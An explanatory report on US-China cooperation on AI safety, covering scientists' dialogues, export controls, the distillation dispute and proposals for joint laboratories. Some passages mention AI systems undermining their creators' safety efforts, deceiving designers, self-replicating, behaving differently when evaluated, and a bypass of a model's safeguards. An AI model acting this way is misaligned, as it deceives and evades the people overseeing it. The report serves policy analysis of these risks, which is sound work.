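| Shanghai, July 2025 | Test models before release and monitor them afterwards | Agree on red lines that others can verify; invest in systems that are safe by design |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the five red lines agreed in Beijing. Under them, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

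In Venice, the scientists discussed the institutions that would enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also contains their most direct request for joint work, in which they asked governments to treat AI safety as a "cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from competition over AI capabilities.

The Shanghai statement repeats much of this. Its main new claim was that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts and tended to do so, whereas the signatories had previously treated loss of control as a future problem. *Special Edition* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, takes this as a sign of greater urgency. The repetition also suggests that governments had done little about the earlier requests. The organisers planned a fifth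 meeting for early 2026, but no statement from it is publicly known.

The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, the 24 officials who lead the Communist Party. IDAIS describes no similar briefing for serving American officials. In Venice, the scientists presented to a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

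### Company researchers and shared documents

Some company staff have signed IDAIS statements. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The head of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing.

More scientists from both countries worked together on the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research that others would have to carry out. Singapore's government organised the first version in 2025 and a second after a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all as individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes among its priorities better safeguards for open-weight models and tests that still work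 when a model can tell that it is being tested. The paper argues that countries often share an interest in such research, at least where it doesn't involve "sensitive intellectual property".

The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts who wrote it had full control over the text, so it doesn't commit any government (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Xiao has since cited it to argue that the United States and China should cooperate on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

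A newsletter commentary, *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), reports that China backed the 2026 edition and the United States declined to. Similarly, the Singapore list of contributors includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and of a Chinese state-affiliated think tank, but nobody from the US government.

### Did the talks lead to the nuclear promise?

The strongest evidence that these talks influenced the two governments is the promise on human control of nuclear weapons that their presidents made in Lima in November 2024. In April of that year, Brookings had published almost the same idea, describing it as a view shared by its team and Tsinghua's. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, later said that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks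 on military AI, went further, telling KPBS that only "years of quiet dialogue" had made the agreement possible.

The timing fits, but both men took part in such dialogues and have reason to think them worthwhile. The US government had also made the same commitment in 2022, so the idea was not new. If the talks mattered, it was probably because they let Chinese experts find out what Americans meant by human control and pass that on to their government. This is plausible, but the public evidence is largely the participants' own word. Beran's account of the military talks is stronger evidence that the method can work, because she was in government and used it herself. However, by September 2026 she was due to become president of an organisation that runs such dialogues.

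The evidence that these talks influenced the incident channel is weaker. The Venice scientists asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Concordia AI, Tsinghua and several Western institutions held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in July 2025. The two governments agreed on their channel 14 months later. But the scientists had wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and the alarm over Mythos could explain the governments' interest on its own.

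Leaders may also adopt the scientists' terms but mean something different by them. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public reference to the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean. The day before, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used the term human control in a wider sense that included preserving human judgment and power.

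### Whom the participants represent

A few people do much of this work. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all four IDAIS statements and sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Meserole is on the Singapore committee too. These documents therefore don't independently confirm each other, and their agreement doesn't show that most AI researchers in either country share the signatories' fears.

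Many Chinese participants are also close to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the IDAIS statements. In August 2026 a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee co-hosted a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing that covered AI, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). A sceptic could conclude that Americans at such meetings hear the official line and give away their own ideas. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warn that talks on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are.

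Edelman replies to sceptics that nobody in an unofficial dialogue speaks for a government, and that its value lies in the ideas. Closeness to the state is also useful, because a message is more likely to reach Chinese leaders if the people who hear it have access to them. Scientists can influence the state too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's government-backed AI safety association to concerns that a small group of Chinese scientists first raised in the late 2010s.

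Chinese participants' closeness to the state makes them more useful for passing messages, though less reliable as independent witnesses. The greater weakness may be on the American side, where many participants have left government and the current administration shows less interest. Three American participants, two of them former officials, went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) argue in *Ahead of Beijing* that staying away would not reduce the risk and would let others write the rules without Americans.

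### No joint experiments so far

None of these dialogues has led to a publicly known joint technical experiment by American and Chinese researchers. The Brookings-Tsinghua war games explored how people might decide in a crisis, not how an AI model behaves. The closest thing may be a set of tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025. The laboratory checked 18 leading models for warning signs such as deception and self-replication, which resemble the Beijing red lines. But its partner on the underlying framework, Concordia AI, is also Chinese.

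American specialists have proposed modest next steps. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they are being evaluated, and how to build sandboxes, the closed computer environments meant to contain a model during a test. Researchers could compare methods for both without sharing a model.

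## Laws and policies that block joint AI development

No single law bans American and Chinese researchers from working on AI together, but narrower rules restrict how they do it. Many of these rules require a licence rather than forbid the work outright. The two governments have also left AI out of their one agreement to support joint science.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement (STA) on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The United States signed it partly to counter the Soviet Union by building ties with China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The STA sets general terms for cooperation but does not require or pay for any particular project. Government agencies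 have made about 70 narrower agreements under it, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion.

In 2009 the two governments used this framework to create the Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme to develop technology together, with more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and companies. Officials on both sides praised it, but some American firms complained that it ignored their worries about sharing valuable know-how and helped Chinese competitors, for instance in electric vehicles. It is probably the closest precedent for an official AI codevelopment programme, which would meet the same complaints today.

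The STA was due to expire in August 2023. After two six-month extensions, it lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December 2024, the governments signed a protocol that renewed it for five years from the lapse date and made it much narrower. A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the pact now covers only "government-to-government cooperation in basic research on areas of mutual benefit". The department added, "This Agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." The Chinese description is similar. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) lists climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality among the fields covered, and AI among those excluded.

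The State Department published the revised text of the STA in April 2025. Under it, joint activities "shall be subject to the laws and regulations in each country", so an AI project under the agreement gets no exemption from export controls. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* quotes a promise of "best efforts to facilitate prompt entry into and exit from its territory" for staff and equipment, and another that neither side should "arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" participants. The American side asked for these protections because it feared for scholars doing fieldwork in China.

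The US-China Science and Technology Agreement (STA) binds only the two governments' agencies, so universities and companies can still work together without it. But they have lost some official backing, because the earlier version explicitly covered scholars and students and the current one does not. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, argues on his blog China IPR that this exclusion is a mistake because private participants are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad. He also reports that American agencies must now clear technology projects within their own government first.

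A joint government test of how AI models fail might still be possible, since testing a model is arguably not "development". But both governments would have to accept that reading, and the American one would face resistance in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, condemned even the narrowed renewal of the science and technology agreement as an attempt to "tie the hands of the incoming administration" (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*).

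### Chips and rented computing power

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones depend on American technology. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. In May 2026 guidance, BIS confirmed that the requirement also applies to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries in other countries (Tolomia, 2026).

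BIS grants some licences. Since January 2026 it has considered applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The seller must show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

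Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but for several years they appeared to be free to rent time on them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

The November 2026 rule closes much of that gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre will provide Chinese-headquartered customers with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also binds operators of these centres, including American companies. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest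 products in an online shop.

A foreign partner can't avoid the rule by signing the rental contract in its own name. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a non-Chinese customer may still need a licence if it is "participating in the training of SI models for" a Chinese company or supplying that company with models. Much of codevelopment would fit that description.

The same rule abolished a Biden-era framework, never enforced, that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. American rules now restrict the machines used to train models more tightly than the models themselves.

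BIS may not have the power to enforce all of this rule. It previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it asked Congress for a law to let it control remote access. Congress has not passed one (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Until a court or Congress settles the question, companies have to treat the rule as binding.

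### Knowledge and access to models

American export controls can apply to conversations within the United States. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague restricted technical information about making advanced chips, the law treats the disclosure as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to universities as well as companies.

The rules exempt published information and research results that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. Most academic AI research falls in this category, so an American professor can write a paper with a colleague in Beijing without asking the Commerce Department for permission. The exemption is much less useful to companies, whose most valuable methods are secret.

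Until June 2026, the general view was that using a model over the internet was not an export. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its model Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

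The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the company had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

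The order applied to Canadians as much as to Chinese citizens, so it was not aimed mainly at joint work with China. But the Commerce Department based it partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm called the order's worldwide scope unprecedented and cited three Bureau of Industry and Security opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that contradicted the idea that remote access is an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

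The restrictions lasted only 18 days, but the department imposed them by private letter, without first publishing a rule, and it could do so again. That is a serious risk for any international project planned around a closed American model.

### Research money and visas

The federal government can also restrict universities through the money it gives them. Applicants for federal research grants must disclose their foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from projects that receive such grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has prohibited grant holders from passing any of its money to collaborators abroad, according to CSIS. That prohibition applies to every country, but it doesn't stop an NIH-funded scientist from working with a Chinese partner who has separate funding.

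Visas affect who can work in the same laboratory. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students. This was not a general ban, but it mattered because research exchange between the two countries consists mostly of Chinese students coming to the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023, while a reported 469 Americans of any level were studying in China. If Chinese students stop coming, there will be few Americans in China to maintain contact.

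### The distillation dispute

In their advisory of 8 September 2026 on distillation, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and used several routes to disguise their access. Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year.

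China's Commerce Ministry issued its denial the next day. Most of the statement, which National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates in full, defends distillation as a normal technique and does not dispute particular acts. The ministry said American companies also distil Chinese models extensively and accused Washington of double standards.

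That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ministry stresses that Chinese developers share their open models with foreign companies, whereas the American complaint is about closed models whose terms of use prohibit the practice. The ministry makes a better argument against the terms themselves, objecting that some American companies impose "broad geographical restrictions" on users and that US security agencies now use state power to support those private contracts.

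The advisory recommended defences to American companies, which already had the right to close accounts that broke their terms, but it did not make anything illegal. It still makes joint research harder, because safety researchers often send a model many thousands of automated questions, which can look like distillation. An American company that gave a Chinese laboratory that kind of access would now be acting against the spirit of its government's advice. The Chinese ministry has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

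### Chinese controls and self-reliance

China also restricts exports of technology and data. Since 2020, its export-control list has required a licence to transfer certain algorithms abroad, including some that recommend content to individual users. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, regulators can review transfers of data they consider important, and CSIS reports that research with Chinese data has become more difficult since then. The revised STA has an annex meant to ease exchanges of government data, but it applies only if the agencies choose to use it.

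These controls do not generally ban AI exports, since Chinese developers release open-weight models. They are a greater obstacle to projects that need hospital records, user data or an unpublished algorithm.

An older Chinese rule affected who owned the results of joint work. American officials worried that it conflicted with the STA, which called for partners to share rights fairly. Cohen summarizes the rule on China IPR as giving China any improvements made there to imported technology. The article of the rule he quotes is less one-sided. It assigns an improvement to "the party making the improvement", so if an American company licensed software to a Chinese partner whose engineers improved it, the Chinese company would own the improvement. Another article made the foreign supplier liable if the use of its technology infringed someone else's rights.

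The United States challenged these regulations at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised them a year later. Cohen, a lawyer, still worries that a ministry could bring back the old terms, because the English text of the STA makes projects subject to each country's "regulations", but the Chinese translation uses a word for a lower kind of official rule. He doesn't report that any ministry has done this. For now, partners can negotiate ownership in advance, which is sensible in any case.

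The Chinese government also has a policy of technological self-reliance. Replying to the distillation charges, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called China's AI development the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The policy does not rule out foreign partners. Mao called for more cooperation in the same answer, and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to strengthen foreign research ties. But the policy gives Chinese developers a reason to avoid depending on American chips or models, and each new American restriction strengthens that reason.

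### Company secrecy

Even if both governments repealed all these rules, the leading companies would still have little interest in building a frontier model together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't share their best training methods with one another. Their terms of use also forbid customers in any country from using their outputs to train competing models. Chinese companies more often publish the weights of their finished models, but the weights don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments.

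Commercial secrecy is a strong obstacle to codevelopment but a weaker one to joint testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results without either company sharing its training methods.

### How the rules would apply to two universities

Suppose an American and a Chinese university want to train a medium-sized model, test whether it behaves differently when it can detect that it is being evaluated, and publish everything.

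The American university should first check whether its partner is on the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations it considers a security risk. The list has long included several Chinese universities with military ties. Sending controlled goods or technology to a listed partner requires a licence, which BIS normally refuses. Suppose this partner is not listed.

The two teams can then legally meet, design the experiment, write code for publication and download an open-weight model to start from. Each should pay its own costs, and the American team may not pass NIH money to the Chinese team. A Chinese student needs a visa to join the American laboratory. Once there, the student can work on the open project but may need a licence to see restricted chip technology in the laboratory next door.

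Computing is more complicated, and the answer depends on where the chips are:

| Where the teams train the model | Position under American rules |
|---|---|
| On the American campus, with the Chinese team logging in | Probably legal without a licence, because the November rule concerns data centres abroad and BIS's older advice does not treat remote access as an export |
| In a rented data centre in a third country | Needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese customers with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips |
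| On the Chinese campus, with newly imported American chips | Needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case for the H200 and similar chips |
| On the Chinese campus, with Huawei's Ascend chips | Legally risky for the American team |

In 2025 BIS warned that using China's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS told users to confirm first that the supplier had all the necessary authorisations.

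The limit on rented computing is generous for academic work. By a standard rule of thumb, 750 H100 chips could train a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens in three or four days. However, the limit appears to apply to all the computing a data centre provides to Chinese customers, not to each project separately, so a small university job could need a licensed data centre if the operator already has large Chinese clients. BIS would not necessarily treat a Chinese university like a company, though a cautious operator would assume so.

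The Chinese team may need its government's approval to send data abroad. Using data that is already public would avoid most of this problem.

After training, the universities can publish the model, because the American control on weights no longer exists and publication would also take the model outside most export rules. Sending it privately to the Chinese team would be somewhat riskier, because that would need a licence if the American team knew of a military intelligence use or if BIS sent the university a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

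The teams may also want to run the same tests on a closed American model. The developer's terms of use determine whether the Chinese researchers can use it. The simplest legal solution is for the American team to run the tests and publish the results. Neither team may train its own model on the closed model's answers if the terms forbid it.

A small, open joint project is mostly legal, but a frontier-scale one would need licences at several stages because it would use far more chips and probably secret methods.

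### Caution that goes beyond the law

Universities and companies also avoid work that the law allows, partly because a mistake can lead to a large fine. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law permits. University lawyers read about such penalties too, although an open AI project is very different from shipping machinery to a blacklisted buyer.

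The meaning of the rules is also uncertain. When BIS issued its November rule, it said that part of the ban on serving Chinese customers from data centres abroad had been in force since 2023. It advised companies that had understood the earlier rule differently to report themselves. An institution can't be sure a project is legally safe if the regulator may later announce a stricter reading of an old rule.

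Fear of prosecution has probably also affected individual scientists. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, led to investigations of many researchers, particularly those of Chinese origin. Joint publications fell after it began, and CSIS quotes a research group that found damage to productivity in many fields, "not just those related to national security". Export controls can't easily explain a decline in fields they barely affect, so researchers' caution is a likely cause there. The pandemic also cut off travel and contact during those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to fear.

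Some of this caution would be fairly easy to reduce. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that make an AI model a security concern, instead of writing to companies one at a time. Researchers whose models fell well short of those criteria would then know they could go ahead.

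## The case for broad cooperation, including joint research

Some researchers and former officials want the American and Chinese governments to relax these rules so that scientists can study AI's dangers together. They stress different parts of the case, but in full it has five steps:

1. Some dangers of AI cross borders.
2. Neither country can remove them alone.
3. Each country has talent and data that the other lacks.
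4. Working together builds the trust that later agreements will need.
5. The two countries should therefore do research together and loosen the rules that prevent it.

Biology is perhaps the clearest example of a danger that neither country can remove alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in the Chinese and American technology industry for 35 years, argues that limits on the largest models won't keep dangerous designs from terrorists, because AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, can run on a laptop. He would instead control the machines that turn designs into molecules. He says all of these machines come from China or the United States. If both governments made manufacturers block known dangerous sequences, someone with a design would struggle to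 produce it, but if only one did, the buyer could go to the other country.

The evidence on talent is also fairly strong. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. The Carnegie Endowment expects that some future breakthroughs in AI safety may come from China, and that both countries "would benefit from sharing them". Data is harder to assess. Chinese companies are arguably ahead in using AI in industry, so their engineers may have seen failures that Americans haven't.

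But talent in both countries isn't enough to justify a joint project, because Americans can already use the model weights and detailed technical papers that Chinese developers publish. Joint work adds most on subjects researchers don't normally publish about, such as failed experiments or ways to get around a model's safeguards.

The claim that joint research builds trust is the weakest step in the argument. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, compares joint safety research to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety, which did not depend on shared laws. That precedent shows that rivals can work together despite distrust, but not that working together reduces it. The Clean Energy Research Center ran joint projects for ten years, and relations between the US and Chinese governments got worse over the same decade, though they might have got worse still without it.

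### What the Chinese government asks for

Chinese officials describe cooperation as a relationship between equals. On 28 September 2026, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He described the dialogue as based on mutual respect and reciprocity, and said the United Nations should be central to a fairer system of AI governance.

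Chinese officials also want an end to US technology restrictions, which they protested in Geneva in 2024. More recently they have extended this complaint to bans on distillation. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discusses a new Chinese argument that such bans are unfair trade and an attempt at technological dominance. She thinks Chinese leaders take AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

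Much of the cooperation that China offers is aimed at countries other than the United States. In July 2026 Xi spoke in person for the first time at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC*. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets his speech as a firm endorsement of open models, and notes new initiatives with South-East Asian countries and with members of China's Belt and Road investment programme. For Chinese officials, then, broad cooperation means working with many countries, while its American supporters mostly mean many kinds of work between the United States and China.

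Chinese officials have consistently asked for technical engagement with Washington but have not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, as Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, acknowledges. Xiao Qian, who works there, is more specific in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. She suggests that the two countries discuss how to evaluate models and test their safety, which is still some way short of joint research.

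Suspicion may explain part of this reticence. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers think American governments seek negotiations when their technological lead is small and rely on pressure when it is large. Others ask why the United States should lead a conversation on safety when it has no basic federal AI law.

### Mutual benefit and American interest

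Graylin bases his case on the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together, and it will feed them both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. With these numbers, hunting the stag is the better bet if the other hunter is more than 7 in 30 (about 23%) likely to join in. Talking beforehand helps because it raises each hunter's confidence in the other.

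In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence and the hares are everyday uses of AI in factories, schools and hospitals. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares. He recommends that both countries concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence together once they better understand how to manage its risks.

This analogy works only if neither country can safely build superintelligence alone. Americans who want to win the race believe that one country can, and that it would then dominate the other. If they are right, a lone hunter can catch the stag and has much less reason to share it. Graylin replies that such a lead would not last, since the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also concedes that the national security side of the contest looks more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted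 to cheat in every round. Cooperation can survive in that game if each player can see and respond to the other's moves, which is a reasonable assumption for published models but not for secret military projects.

Paul Triolo argues that American policy has damaged safety as well as trade. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he writes that "no globally acceptable set of guardrails can be established" without Chinese officials and companies. In 2025 he proposed loosening controls on chips used for inference (running a finished model) to build confidence. He also wanted Chinese companies to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where leading developers share safety methods.

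Membership of the forum could have practical value. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US nuclear security agency and Anthropic have built filters that detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, and are sharing the method with other developers through the forum. Chinese members could presumably use it too. This would make Chinese models less useful to terrorists and give little military help to a government that already has nuclear weapons. However, several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which would complicate their membership.

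Other Americans defend engagement out of self-interest. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, calls dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She says that talks let Americans see where Chinese AI is going, and that without them Americans would find it harder to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade Congress, but it gives Chinese officials who hear it a reason to share less, which conflicts with the hope that contact will build trust.

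Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, is also more guarded about sharing. He notes in *MAD problem*, a May 2026 press article, that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI. The article suggests that both countries could agree on common tests and keep the results to themselves. This form of coordination would give up much of what joint research is supposed to add.

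A small capability gain for a rival need not rule out sharing a safety technique. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that useful safety techniques may also make models more capable, but suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt one that made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety that precisely.

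### A "protective umbrella" for defence

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Chinese officials asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos but did not get it. Triolo's most unusual proposal, the "protective umbrella" he described for DigiChina, would include China in efforts to protect critical infrastructure with models like Mythos.

He did not say how this would work. The most generous version would let Chinese banks or telephone companies use such a model to examine their own software, perhaps through an American service that recorded every request. But attackers could use the same tool to find security flaws, and the operator might not be able to tell whose software a customer was examining. Any access would also have to be allowed under American export rules, which in June 2026 briefly barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models.

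A safer version would share the findings but keep the model in the United States. American engineers would use it to search for security flaws, then send their Chinese counterparts a description of each flaw and a fix. Graylin similarly proposes that each country report weaknesses it finds in the other's banks and power grids.

Some of this protection exists already. Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), and Chinese users of those products can install the published fixes. An umbrella would add most for software that only Chinese institutions use. American intelligence agencies also have the strongest reason to keep quiet about flaws in that software, because they can use unreported ones to break into Chinese networks. The proposal makes good sense as a defense against criminals, but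 it would require both governments to give up some ability to spy on each other.

### Proposals for joint laboratories

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, make the fullest proposal for codevelopment. They reject a ban on advanced AI because both countries would lose its civilian benefits. They also doubt that a promise between the two governments to share their best models would work, since either might secretly keep a better one. They propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek" and keeping it ahead of every competitor. Both countries would then have the best model, so neither would need to fear the other's.

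Both governments would channel their AI investments into the laboratory. It would combine the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of the two original companies and train one base model, which its staff would then adapt into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would split inference computing roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies of it. Goldstein and Salib don't say where the laboratory would be, what its legal ownership would look like or who would settle disputes.

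Their plan also doesn't fully solve the problem of secret models. Scientists from both countries would learn the joint laboratory's methods, and either government could hire some of them to improve on those methods in a secret project at home, which would then start from the frontier. OpenSeek could deter this only if it had so many more chips and researchers than any national project that cheating wasn't worthwhile, and each government would need some way to check that the other had really put its resources into OpenSeek.

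Graylin proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Laboratories around the world would stop duplicating one another's work and use existing data centres to build one very capable model, which companies could then adapt for medicine or business. He names no funder, host or owner. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage uses the same label for a quite different plan, in which a coalition of companies and countries would start small, build highly secure chips and data centres, and speed up safety research.

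Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that the United States and China share AI research without a joint laboratory. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his plan, in which the two countries would make a verified deal to slow AI's progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, including those for alignment (making a model's goals match its developers' intentions). Each country could keep its own laboratories, but the laboratories' most valuable secrets would become public.

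Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* (2026) is much more modest. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China and drafted the text with an AI model, suggests a permanent dialogue that would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, with working groups and "joint research where appropriate". Bessent and He Lifeng would lead it. Bishop doubts that the politics will allow it.

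Both governments would struggle to staff even this version. The main American centre of expertise in testing frontier models is CAISI, a Commerce Department body with no regulatory power. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, Asia Society reports. China has no equivalent with clear authority. A joint testing programme would be a more realistic first project than a joint model, but each government would first have to give someone the authority to run it.

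### The dispute over chip controls

Opponents of broad cooperation say that China would use it to get rid of the controls that preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote in May 2026 that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He says its first priority is to catch up with the United States.

The Geneva talks support his view. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Chinese commentators are also open about wanting this. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, lists access to technology and looser export controls among the issues China "truly cares about".

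Graylin responds in part that the controls have achieved little. He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening them, and that a Chinese food-delivery company has trained a frontier-sized model entirely on Huawei chips. But the gap might have shrunk further without the controls. China didn't rush to buy Nvidia's H200 when Washington allowed sales, but Lizzi Lee reports that China's top AI companies want the chips and that officials held back purchases for fear of becoming dependent on them. Graylin accepts that controls have hampered Chinese chipmakers in the short term and might buy time in a war. He wants to narrow them to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, not abolish them.

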